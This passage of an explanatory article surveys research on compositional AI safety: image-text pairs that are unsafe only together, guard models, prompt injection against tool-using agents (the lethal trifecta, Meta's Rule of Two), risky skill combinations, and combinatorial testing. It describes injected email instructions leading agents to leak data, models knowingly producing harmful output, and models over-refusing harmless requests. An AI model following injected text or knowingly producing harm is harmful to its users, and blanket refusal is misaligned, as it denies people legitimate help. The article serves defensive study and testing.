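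| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 |

The paper's main conclusion is that models are more dangerous when they combine several images or edit over several turns than when they work from a written request. This was true of GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 was worse only over several turns, and the three open models produced less harm on both tasks. The most likely reason is that the open models are bad at these harder tasks. Lee and colleagues warn that a low harm rate can reflect a failure to follow instructions. If so, open models could become more dangerous on these tasks as they improve.

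GPT-5 was much safer when its output was text, failing on 6.2% of text-only requests and 12.7% of requests that combined an image with text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are the newest leading models in these tests, but both are well behind today's best, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

### Filter, combination or action?

A dangerous pair can get through for at least three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. A filter may have checked each input separately, the model may have failed to combine the inputs, or the model may have detected the danger and helped anyway.

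SIUO ran its cases through the input safety filters of Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini, which let through 94.8% and 96.0% of them, respectively. The paper reports this as evidence that the inputs are harmless, but it also means that such filters would stop few of these combinations of image and text.

The alternative is a *guard model*, a separate AI model that judges the image and the request together. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on 1.5 million examples. Their best guard averaged an F1 of 79.7 on seven tests involving images, compared with 75.6 for the best existing guard and 45.1 for Llama Guard 4. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls if a guard misses unsafe content or flags safe content. The tests cover image safety in general, so they don't show how often a guard would catch harmless images and harmless text that are unsafe together.

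The training labels may also be unreliable for requests that are unsafe only when the text and image are combined. Three existing guards labelled the requests, and an example got the most severe label only if all three classified it as unsafe. One of the guards reads only text, so it is unlikely to classify a harmless question as unsafe.

To study the model itself, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made 60 pairs of images that differ only by a small local edit, such as a change in the colour of the traffic light. They gave the model each image with the same request and required it to answer yes or no to whether the combination was safe. They separately asked a factual question about the edit, such as "Is the traffic light red?", to check whether the model had detected the relevant detail.

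| Model | Unsafe images judged safe, out of 60 | Of these, detail seen | Safe images judged unsafe, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24 | 19 | 8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39 | 30 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 12 | 22 |

In 61 of the 78 missed cases, the model had detected the detail. Two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, showed the same pattern in 47 of 56 missed cases. Better visual perception would therefore fix only a minority of these failures.

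The researchers then traced how the information moved inside the models. Normally it passes from the edited part of the image to the words that follow the image in the input, and then to the position where the model produces its answer. When a model had seen a hazard but missed the danger, the edited region still carried the usual signal, but the model barely used it to judge safety. Under the safety question, the words after the image picked up only 9–20% of the shift found in correctly judged pairs, compared with 75–85% under the factual question, such as what colour the light was.

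This is a failure to combine the inputs rather than a case of ignoring a known danger, because a model can identify a red light without inferring that it makes crossing dangerous.

Xiao and colleagues studied the same distinction by reading 200 failed replies from Qwen3-VL-8B, half from SIUO and half from cases where the image itself was unsafe. In 37% of the replies, there was no sign that the model had detected the risky object. In the other 63%, the model discussed the object without raising any safety concern. Reading replies gives weaker evidence than asking the model directly, since a model can detect something and not mention it.

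The closest test of the third cause is in *UniSAFE*. Lee and colleagues had each model judge its own output, then compared its verdicts with those of outside judges. In some cases, a model recognised the harm but produced the output anyway. However, their score measures overall agreement, so it doesn't show how often this happened. Most of the leading models scored around 60%, which suggests that many also failed to recognise harm in their own output.

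### The cost of more caution

A model can catch every dangerous pair by refusing everything. Chameleon, an open model tested in Uni-SafeBench, comes close to doing this. It refused 93% of the safe-plus-safe cases and gave safe responses in 99%, but scored only 24.5% on a general multiple-choice test about images. Peng and colleagues included such general tests to expose this behaviour, but did not measure how often models refuse harmless requests that merely look sensitive.

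Gemma-3-12B has a milder form of the problem. It missed the fewest unsafe images in the table above but wrongly rejected the most safe ones. If a pair counts as correct only when the model accepts the safe image and rejects the unsafe one, rejecting both earns no credit. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL got 28 of 60 pairs right, Gemma-3 got 23, and InternVL3 got 15, the number expected from random guessing.

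Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tried to repair the lost connection. They found the parts of each image that would push the following words most strongly towards an "unsafe" verdict, and greatly increased the model's attention to those parts. Across the three models, the number of correct pairs rose from 66 to 93 out of 180. Lowering the threshold for calling something unsafe gave at most 78 correct pairs. The repair also helped on MSSBench, a benchmark that *SafeRI* (2026) describes as evenly divided between safe and unsafe visual contexts.

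Xiao and colleagues instead relied on the fact that models usually refuse requests whose text is dangerous. They compared a model's internal activity on those requests with its activity on dangerous image-text pairs it had missed, then added a refined version of the difference to its activity while it was running.

| Model | Unsafe on SIUO | Unsafe on HoliSafe, both parts harmless | Safe and helpful on SIUO |
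|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% → 19.8% | 56.7% → 19.4% | 38.2% → 69.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% → 23.4% | 82.2% → 21.6% | 33.7% → 61.0% |

The last column shows that the improvement doesn't come only from more unhelpful refusals. The refinement was important for keeping the model helpful. Without it, Gemma-3 was unsafe on only 11.4% of SIUO, but its score on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary image questions, fell from 62.8 to 56.0. With the refinement, the MM-Vet score was 62.3.

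The MM-Vet result is less reassuring because Xiao and colleagues also used the MM-Vet questions to tune the method. Scores on two other general tests changed little, but ordinary questions are far from the boundary between safe and dangerous combinations, and every SIUO case is dangerous. Neither kind of test would show whether the model had started treating safe combinations as dangerous, for example by warning people not to cross on green.

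### Who decided that each part was harmless?

All these results assume that each part is harmless alone. For SIUO, the researchers and colleagues who volunteered judged the cases and kept only those that everybody approved. Their standard for "safe" was "not significantly harmful", which allows parts that hint at harm. Two independent researchers later checked the 167 human-written cases and reported disagreements on 1.8% of them. They picked the safe answer out of two while seeing a written warning about the danger, so their check tested whether the combination is dangerous, not whether each part is harmless alone.

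For the traffic-light set, two annotators independently checked every image and every request, but the models' answers raise some doubt about the result. When the researchers showed the 60 unsafe images without a request, Gemma-3 flagged 23 as unsafe, while the other two models flagged five and four. Gemma-3 may be too cautious, but the images include a cracked helmet and a detergent pod on a child's saucer, which many people would find worrying even without a request.

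The set also has 57 pairs in which the image stays the same and one word of the request changes, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing. Qwen2.5-VL got 43 of these right with the image and 23 without it, while guessing would get about 14. Some of the wording therefore seems to reveal the danger without the image. Hateful Memes controls for this better because it includes variants with a changed image as well as variants with a changed caption.

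People also disagree when they judge an image and its text together. Agreement beyond chance among the Hateful Memes annotators was 68.4 out of a possible 100, which Kiela and colleagues call moderate. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, the original five-level labels exactly matched the most common human judgment in only 52.5% of a sample, though 83.8% were within one level. Wang and colleagues found the most confusion between neighbouring levels, so a difference of a few points between two models' scores may reflect where the labellers set the boundaries between levels.

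## AI agents with permitted tools that are dangerous together

An AI agent can be safe with any one of its tools and still expose its user to data theft when it has several. Developers have simple rules against some dangerous combinations, and a computer can check these rules almost instantly. Deciding which combinations to forbid is harder. When researchers tried a list of ten forbidden combinations on real agent tools, it raised more than four false alarms for every genuine risk.

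### Three ordinary abilities

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent these three abilities at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

All three are common. People often connect tools to an agent so that it can use their private data, and an assistant that answers email has to read the inbox. Any web page or message from a stranger is untrusted content. An agent can send information out even without a messaging tool, because a request to load an image can carry data to another computer.

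The danger comes from *prompt injection*, Willison's term for attacks that mix an attacker's instructions into the text a model reads. Language models can't reliably tell these instructions from their user's. Suppose a stranger's email tells an agent to forward the user's password resets. An agent with all three abilities can read the instruction, find the messages and send them. The attack fails if the agent can't access private data, doesn't read untrusted content, or can't send data out.

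One tool can supply several of these abilities. An inbox contains both private data and messages from strangers, so adding any tool that can send information gives the agent all three. A tool for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three by itself.

Software companies have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the route by which data could leave. But the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to AI models, makes it easy to combine tools from different sources. Users increasingly do this, and no single supplier then controls the whole set.

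### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of state changes because his own version covered only data theft.

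If each property is either present or absent, there are eight combinations, and the rule forbids only the one with all three. Every pair of properties is allowed, so pairwise checks would forbid nothing. Separate constraints would have to ban the same property for every agent, whereas the Rule of Two lets developers choose which one to limit. Meta gives these examples:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the developer limits the third |
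|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | a person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | the browser runs in isolation, without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | a filter checks who wrote the data before the agent reads it |

There are two exceptions. An agent that needs all three properties in one session may have them under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because instructions from a malicious web page may remain in the agent's context.

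The rule is meant to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Willison doubts that this will happen soon, citing tests in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts. He called the rule the best practical advice available, but later objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", even though an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can do damage without seeing private data.

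One of the rule's authors replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only where nothing important is at stake. This answers the objection only if developers can correctly identify every sensitive system. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

The exception for human approval is another weak point. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that people tire of approval requests and tend to grant overly broad permissions. Meta also acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning and says that following the rule is not enough to make an agent secure.

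Limiting the rule to one session leaves another gap. Suppose an agent with A and C browses the web and saves notes that include a stranger's instructions. In a later session, an agent with B and C treats those notes as trustworthy. Each session follows the rule, but the instructions have reached an agent with private data and a way to send it out. To prevent this, developers would have to treat anything derived from untrusted content as untrusted too.

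### Separation of duties

Companies faced a similar problem long before AI agents. Permission to add suppliers to the accounts is routine, and so is permission to approve payments, but an employee with both could invent a supplier and pay it. *Separation of duties* prevents this by requiring different people to hold the two permissions. The practice began in accounting, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), and NIST's catalogue of security controls now includes it.

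Parisel (2026) notes in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that Kuhn studied how to enforce separation of duty by making certain roles mutually exclusive. Kuhn later counted the conditions behind software failures.

A complete ban on holding both permissions can be stricter than necessary. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes later work that let the restriction depend on what had already happened. For example, an employee might be allowed to prepare some payments and approve others, but never to approve one they had prepared. The Rule of Two is closer to this version because an agent's permissions can change between sessions.

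However, separation of duties leaves the dangerous combination within the organisation and relies on the second person to refuse an improper request. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns that agents may simply approve one another's requests, which amounts to self-approval. If both agents use the same model, text that misleads one may also mislead the other.

Parisel therefore proposes assessing each agent together with the agents it can influence. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. This approach is deliberately cautious because it counts possible influence, whether or not any occurs.

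Developers can also enforce separation in the software that runs the agents. In *L3M* (2026), an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. In one design built on this system, one agent builds a program but can't run it, and a second agent runs the program but can't change it.

### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Cosimo Spera, March 2026) gives a general model of such combinations. A *capability* is anything an agent can do or obtain, and a rule lists one or more capabilities that together make another available.

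The *closure* of a set of capabilities is every capability the agent can eventually reach from it. The calculation starts with the set, adds the capabilities provided by every rule whose prerequisites are all present, and repeats this step until nothing changes. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

Spera's proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together provide f.

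1. Start with u₁ alone. The rule also needs u₂, so the closure is just {u₁}, which is safe.
2. Start with u₂ alone. The rule also needs u₁, so the closure is just {u₂}, which is safe.
3. Start with both. The rule applies and adds f, so the closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

Two safe sets can therefore have an unsafe union, which is all the theorem states.

Agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule has at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, we could trace any forbidden capability back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and the agent that held it would be unsafe on its own.

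The same calculation works for the email example. Suppose an inbox gives an agent access to private data and untrusted content, a web browser gives it access to untrusted content and a way to send data out, and data theft becomes possible when the agent has all three.

| Tools at the start | Added in the first round | Added in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | private data, untrusted content | nothing |
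| Browser | untrusted content, a way out | nothing |
| Inbox and browser | private data, untrusted content, a way out | data theft |

### Minimal unsafe sets

A *minimal unsafe set* is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one of its members is removed. In the email example, the inbox and the browser form one, and so do the three abilities. The interaction order is the number of members, so the theft has order two if we count tools and three if we count abilities. With the GitHub tool, the order is one if we count tools.

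In Spera's model, adding a capability never makes an unsafe set safe. An agent is therefore safe exactly when its capabilities include no minimal unsafe set, and a complete list of these sets would define the safety condition exactly.

A set is minimal if it is unsafe but removing any one member makes it safe. Checking this takes one closure calculation for the full set and one for each member removed, so a set of 20 capabilities needs 21 calculations, each of which is fast. The paper states that this problem is coNP-complete, but that can't be right unless P = NP, because this method is efficient.

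Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is the hard part because there can be so many. Suppose a forbidden result requires ten steps, each of which can be done with either of two permissions. Choosing one permission for each step gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets from only 20 permissions. With 30 steps and 60 permissions, there are over a billion.

Finding the smallest unsafe set is also hard in general. If each tool can supply several of the necessary steps, finding the fewest tools that supply them all is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

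A single closure calculation is enough to check an agent or a group of agents, without the list that Spera suggests computing once in advance to make later checks quick. The list is more useful to a designer deciding which permissions to keep apart.

### What the theorem and its data establish

Spera acknowledges that the point is "not a new mathematical observation". It was already known in logic programming, and security researchers have studied combinations of permissions for decades. He presents his contribution as applying the point to AI agents. He works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so he has a commercial interest in their adoption, but anyone can check the proof, which has three steps.

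The paper also examines 900 records of multi-step tasks from two benchmarks for AI tool use. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed several prerequisites (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench).

These figures count joint requirements, which can be harmless. In the paper's travel example, an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. Spera didn't count how many of the 383 records with joint requirements led to anything forbidden. A program inferred the requirements in the ToolBench records, and people checked only a tenth of them. Results from two further benchmarks were still pending.

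### Who would supply the rules?

The closure calculation is only as accurate as its list of rules. If someone omits the single rule in Spera's example, the closure of u₁ and u₂ is just {u₁, u₂}, and the calculation certifies the dangerous pair as safe. It gives no warning because it can't distinguish a missing rule from a harmless combination. A false rule does less damage, since it only blocks something useful.

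The model also can't represent safeguards properly. It treats every subset of a safe set of tools as safe, so it never flags the removal of a tool from that set, even one that warns the user about unusual payments. Uber removed a protection in this way when it switched off a car's built-in emergency braking. The model can't represent Meta's one-way switch either, because that switch depends on an agent losing a capability.

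Tool makers know what their own tools do but not what else a user will install. Meta suggests labeling each tool with whichever of the three properties it has. Tool makers would provide the labels, and one shared rule would cover the combination. This would work only for dangers that the three properties describe.

Writing rules for a particular organisation requires local knowledge. Parisel leaves it to whoever owns the organisation's security policy to list the possible actions and decide what level of influence counts as serious. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that systems with fixed rules "demand exacting policy specifications", which many users would struggle to write.

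Spera suggests learning the rules from records of past tasks but leaves this as an open problem. Like demonstrations of safe driving, such records would not include any dangerous combination that nobody had tried.

Many applications use simpler controls. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), 77.2% of applications had a way to enable or disable individual tools or the servers that provide them. The most common arrangement, in 40.0% of applications, was an allow list with a log of the agent's activity but no approval step before each action. An ordinary allow list constrains each tool separately.

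### Combinations in a real marketplace

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often dangerous combinations occur among *skills*, packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. They downloaded 1,520 skills from the marketplace ClawHub and used a scanner to label each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They then looked for ten forbidden combinations.

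| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Skills scanned | 1,520 |
| Skills with no forbidden combination alone | 651 |
| Possible pairs of those skills | 211,575 |
| Pairs with a forbidden combination | 47,075 (22%) |
| Estimated pairs with a genuine risk | about 8,600 (4%) |

The last row is much less certain than the others. The researchers audited 200 matches between a pair of skills and a forbidden combination. One person made the final judgments after seeing the verdicts of two AI models. After adjusting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all matches were genuine, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 27%. The estimate of 8,600 pairs also assumes that when a pair matches several forbidden combinations, either all the matches are genuine or none are.

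The scanner raised many false alarms because it searched for telltale phrases in the documentation as well as the code. For example, it could count "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill used credentials. The most common forbidden combination, reading files and sending data over a network, was a real risk in only two of the 20 cases audited.

Suppose a user picks ten of the 651 skills at random. Those ten skills form 45 pairs. On average, the scanner would flag about ten of the pairs, and about two of those would be genuine risks. Users don't choose skills at random, but this many false alarms could easily lead them to ignore the warnings.

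Three of the ten forbidden combinations had no effect on the number of flagged pairs, because each contains a shorter forbidden combination. The other seven each consist of two capabilities. With this list, any set of three or more skills that breaks the policy contains a single skill or a pair that also breaks it, so checking triples would find nothing new.

Willison's condition differs because three separate tools could each supply one part of it. The list omits exposure to untrusted content, so it forbids combining reading private files with sending data even when a stranger has no way to give the agent instructions. This makes the check simpler than the Rule of Two but also stricter.

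*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looked for paths by which one skill's output could lead to a harmful action by another. It found 612 insecure combinations among 13,598 ClawHub skills that had passed the marketplace's own checks. Only 13.7% of these combinations, or about 84, consisted entirely of skills that a separate single-skill scanner also rated safe. A stricter check of individual skills might therefore have prevented many of the others, though perhaps by blocking useful skills.

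Those 13,598 skills form about 92 million pairs, so 612 is a far smaller share than the 4% Wang and colleagues estimated. But Wang's team counted pairs whose capabilities could be dangerous together, while Li's team counted paths that its search found and its further checks supported. Neither figure measures how often users install these combinations or suffer harm from them.

### From possible to actual harm

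Having the necessary tools doesn't mean an agent will misuse them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave six models the same explicitly harmful request and found that installing a supposedly dangerous pair of skills didn't make them more willing to comply. The models agreed in 11 of 18 trials with that pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 17 of 18 with no skills.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), by contrast, reports harmful outcomes in none of the trials with the first skill alone, 1.4% with the second alone, and an average of 33.6% with both. The combined rate varied widely between models and exceeded 90% for DeepSeek-V4.

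Experimental design probably explains much of the difference. Wang's team used a request that already described the harmful action, so a model could agree to it without using anything from the skills. In the other experiment, the first skill found a target and the second acted on it, so the harm depended on the agent passing information between them. A test that asks a model directly for the harmful result could therefore miss the effect of combining the skills.

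## How to check an AI system for dangerous combinations

A tester who has a list of factors can try nearly every combination of up to four of them in a few hundred tests. Writing the list is harder, because nobody can name everything that affects how an AI system responds to ordinary language, and a factor that isn't on the list goes untested. The steps below use a made-up example, an office agent that reads its user's email and files and can send messages.

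### Choose the factors

Hazard analysis is a better starting point than a list of the agent's settings. In a common method called STPA, analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and work out which hazards could lead to them. They then ask which of the system's actions would be unsafe, and in what circumstances. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies this method to AI tools that help with safety analysis. One hazard it found was a tool emailing a report while errors in it were unresolved. Emailing reports and finding errors in a draft are both normal, but the combination is dangerous, so the factors to test are the circumstances that make an action unsafe.

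Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, suggest looking at each stage of an agent's work. An agent may find two matching contacts and silently pick one, act on outdated information, or never check that an action worked. The researchers also vary how much the user delegates, up to telling the agent not to ask for confirmation.

For the office agent, this could lead to 12 factors with three levels each:

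| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send | none | with approval | without approval |
| Data sensitivity | public | internal | confidential |
| Source of instructions | user | colleague | text in an outside email |
| Urgency | none | today | within minutes |
| Recipient | colleague | customer | unknown address |
| Undoing the action | easy | slow | impossible |
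| Contacts matching the name | one | two | none |
| Age of the data | current | a week old | contradicted by a newer file |
| Steps in the task | one | five | twenty |
| Notes in memory | none | from the user | from an outside email |
| User | watching | reachable | away |
| Language | English | another | mixed |

A language model can draft a table of the factors to test and their possible values. In IBM's *Combinatorial Test Design Model Creation using Large Language Models*, models easily supplied both for common testing scenarios. If the danger is unusual, someone who knows the system still needs to review the draft.

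### Count the combinations

The 12 factors have three levels each, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, full combinations. The factors form 66 pairs with nine combinations each, for a total of 594 pairs of levels, and 220 groups of three with 27 combinations each, for a total of 5,940 triples. The last column below assumes that each test picks each factor's level at random with equal probability.

| Levels that must coincide | Combinations | Chance that a test includes a given one | Tests for a 95% chance of trying it |
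|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 594 | 1 in 9 | 26 |
| 3 | 5,940 | 1 in 27 | 80 |
| 4 | 40,095 | 1 in 81 | 242 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 1 in 531,441 | about 1.6 million |

The third row comes from solving 1 − (80/81)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which applies to one particular four-way combination. Across all four-way combinations, 242 random tests would still miss about 5%, or nearly 2,000. For a 95% chance of missing none, the team needs about 1,100 tests. For small combinations, a covering array needs fewer tests than random sampling. For example, 15 well-chosen tests can include all 594 pairs.

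### Exclude only what is impossible

Some combinations can't occur. The office agent needs one step to open an outside email and another to act on it, so a one-step task can't involve instructions from an outside email. Excluding that pair removes 59,049 full combinations, 30 triples and 405 four-way combinations.

The team shouldn't simply delete the tests that contain an impossible pair, because each may be the only test of some other, possible pair. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a system has three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One rule about an operating system, a browser and a network reduces the 36 full combinations to 34, and nine tests that obey the rule still cover every pair.

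Finding the smallest such set can be hard. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies on/off settings. When no pairs are forbidden, a formula gives the minimum number of tests that cover every pair. N tests are enough for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) settings, so six tests can handle ten settings and seven can handle 15. Forbidding some pairs makes the problem NP-hard.

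The team presents the first exact method based on integer programming for this case, and a faster approximate method that also often finds the smallest set. Both methods first need a full list of impossible combinations, including those that follow from the stated rules. For example, if A can't be on without B, and B can't be on without C, then A can't be on without C. The methods cover only pairs of on/off settings, so they don't directly apply to the office agent's three levels or to larger combinations.

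The more serious mistake is to exclude a combination that is merely unlikely or against the rules. For example, a user who has just typed a request may leave during a 20-step task, even though a tester might assume the user is still there. Similarly, if somebody can give the agent confidential files despite a company policy against it, combinations that include those files belong in the tests.

### Measure what existing tests cover

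The team probably has some tests already. Someone can label each one with its 12 levels, and a program can then count which combinations occur. Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives a small example with four on/off settings, a to d, and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111:

| Pair of settings | Values covered | Values missing |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 of 4 | 11 |
| a and c | 3 of 4 | 11 |
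| a and d | 3 of 4 | 10 |
| b and c | 2 of 4 | 01, 10 |
| b and d | 4 of 4 | none |
| c and d | 4 of 4 | none |

The four tests cover 19 of the 24 pairs of values, or 79%. Kuhn covers the other five with three more tests, though two (1100 and 1010) would be enough.

This count also shows which factors always change together. In another of Kuhn's examples, one variable always determines another. Each has four values, so they could form 16 pairs, but only four appear. The office agent's tests may have a similar pattern. If the user makes the request in every test that involves confidential files, the tests include confidential files and instructions from outside emails, but never both at once.

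Kuhn also measured the coverage of tests for a spacecraft with 82 variables and found that a small number of variables accounted for the poorly covered triples. In such a case, a few new tests that vary those variables can cover many of the missing combinations.

### Add tests, and run some of them again

The same agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. Suppose the office agent sends a confidential file to a stranger in 20% of runs when four conditions hold: it is allowed to send files without approval, the file is confidential, the instructions come from an outside email, and the email demands an answer within minutes. A random run has a 1 in 405 chance of including all four conditions and showing the failure. Testers would need 1,212 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 242 if the agent failed every time the four conditions held.

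With the same number of runs, the team is more likely to find a failure by testing new combinations than by repeating tests. Running 1,210 different random tests once each gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure, while running 242 tests five times each gives 87%. Repeats are useful for checking that a failure is real and for deciding how far to trust a pass. Even 14 passes in a row are weak evidence that the agent is safe on a test, since an agent that fails 20% of the time would still pass 14 times in a row about 4% of the time.

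### Shrink each failure

A failing test of the office agent has 12 levels, one for each factor, and most of them probably don't contribute to the failure. To find the ones that do, the team can take a similar test that passes and reset the failing test's factors, one at a time, to their levels in the passing test. The team keeps each reset if the agent still fails and undoes it otherwise. The process ends when resetting any one of the remaining factors stops the failure.

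This is a simple form of *delta debugging*, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* treats a failing case as a working case plus a set of changes, and gives each trial three possible outcomes: the failure occurs, it doesn't, or the trial is unresolved. The third outcome matters for agents. If the email server was down during a trial, the absence of a leak doesn't show that the last factor the team reset was necessary.

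The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single condition makes the failure disappear. It isn't always the smallest cause. Suppose the office agent also leaks files whenever its memory contains notes from an outside email and the user is away. A failing test with all six conditions could shrink to the original four or to these two, depending on which factors the team resets first. Shrinking the same test again in a different order may reveal a second cause.

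Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the method to an elevator controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm controlled by an AI model, all of which behave differently from run to run. They run each reduced case 30 times by default and compare how often the failure occurs with how often it occurs in the original. They accept the reduction if the odds of failure in the original are at most 1.68 times the odds in the reduced case and the failures look similar. A faster version tries promising reductions once and repeats them only when necessary. The reduced cases often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the reduction had removed parts of the run that added random variation.

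The 30 runs still leave room for error. Suppose the office agent fails the original test in 18 of 30 runs, so the odds are 18 to 12. A reduced case then has to fail at least 15 times. If resetting an irrelevant factor leaves the true failure rate at 60%, the reduced case will fail fewer than 15 times in about 10% of such tests, and the team will wrongly keep that factor. With eight irrelevant factors, the chance of keeping at least one is about 56%.

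An extra condition makes the resulting rule too narrow. If the team wrongly concludes that the failure happens only in English, its rule won't stop the agent from leaking files in other languages. So the surviving conditions are worth testing again with more runs.

### Write the joint rule and test it

The team could require the agent to get approval when all four conditions hold. Before adopting this rule, the team should test all 81 combinations of the four factors' levels, varying the other eight factors from test to test. These tests may show that "today" is as dangerous as "within minutes". The team could also drop urgency from the rule and require approval whenever the other three conditions hold. The user would see more approval requests, but the rule would no longer depend on software judging how urgent an email sounds.

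The next tests need new emails, files and names, because a rule can fit the original failure too closely. Chen and colleagues measured how well rules work in new situations. They took existing agent safety tests, used a language model to write a rule that prevented each unsafe result, and kept a compact set of those rules. Vague rules such as "MUST verify all data" didn't work. When they gave the rules to agents in newly generated situations, with the same environments and tools, more than 20% of the new cases were still unsafe.

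That figure shows that rules written from one set of failures can leave many others uncovered. It isn't a failure rate for normal use, because the researchers wrote the new cases to provoke unsafe actions. Also, another AI model judged the results, and the main tests used small, old models such as GPT-4o mini.

The team also has to check that the rule doesn't block safe work. *DDOR* (2026) uses delta debugging to find the shortest phrases that make a model refuse harmless requests, then pairs those phrases to make new tests. In one example, a request about misleading narratives and convincing hoaxes is for a magic show. For the office agent, a similar test might be an urgent outside email that asks for a public brochure.

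A small loss of general usefulness takes many runs to detect. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers need to run a benchmark about nine times for each agent to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points, and 36 times to detect a difference of one point.

### Improve a rule learned from examples

Suppose the team instead learns a rule from records of acceptable actions. In these records, the agent has sent confidential files to colleagues and public files to unknown addresses, but never confidential files to unknown addresses. The learned box includes that last combination even though it never appears in the records, so the team can ask the person responsible for the data whether it is acceptable.

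A box with 12 factors has 4,096 corners, too many to ask a person about. These corners contain only 264 different pairs of extreme levels, and by the formula of Serra and colleagues, seven questions can cover them all if no pair is impossible. If the person rejects a case, the team still has to find which of its levels are responsible, for example by shrinking the case.

Each rejected case should go into the training data labeled "unsafe", because accepted cases alone can't show that a rule limiting each variable separately is the wrong kind of rule.

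To see whether the factors interact, the team can also fit two models to its test results. The first gives each level of each factor its own effect on the pass rate and multiplies these effects together. The second adds a correction for every pair of levels from different factors. With the 12 factors, the first model has 25 numbers to estimate and the second has 289, so the second will fit the existing results better even if its corrections are only noise. The team can compare the models fairly by testing their predictions on combinations that weren't used to fit either one.

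The team has to choose those combinations carefully, because a model can't learn a correction for a pair that is missing from its data. The team could hold out every test that combines a confidential file, an outside email and a deadline within minutes, but keep the tests that contain only two of these. If the second model predicts the held-out results better, the pairs interact. If neither model predicts them well, the danger may depend on three or more levels together. The team can't determine this from covering arrays alone. Arif and colleagues note that earlier deep learning work used these arrays for test diversity and coverage, but didn't model how interactions affect behaviour.

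### Language has no parameter list

A program's settings are written down, so a tester can list them. The office agent's input is an email, so someone has to choose factors, such as urgency, to describe it. The coverage figures depend on which factors they choose.

Suppose the agent leaks the file only if the outside email is also a reply in an existing conversation, and every test uses a new email. The team could run all combinations of its 12 factors, report 100% coverage and never see the failure.

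Suppose a tenth of the test emails are replies. The agent will fail some tests with the four dangerous conditions and pass others, and the team may attribute the difference to the model's randomness. The team can check this by running the agent many times on one email, then running it on many different emails with the same 12 levels. If the results vary much more between emails than between runs of the same email, something about the emails that isn't on the list is affecting the results.

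Another approach avoids choosing factors by measuring which parts of a neural network the tests activate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, including coverage of a network's internal states. But *M³-Test* cites evidence that activating more neurons doesn't necessarily find more defects. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* calls statistical and structural measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the challenges of autonomous systems. The NIST project is developing measures of the conditions a system may meet, such as rain, fog and pedestrians, but somebody must again list those conditions.

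### Combinatorial tests of language models

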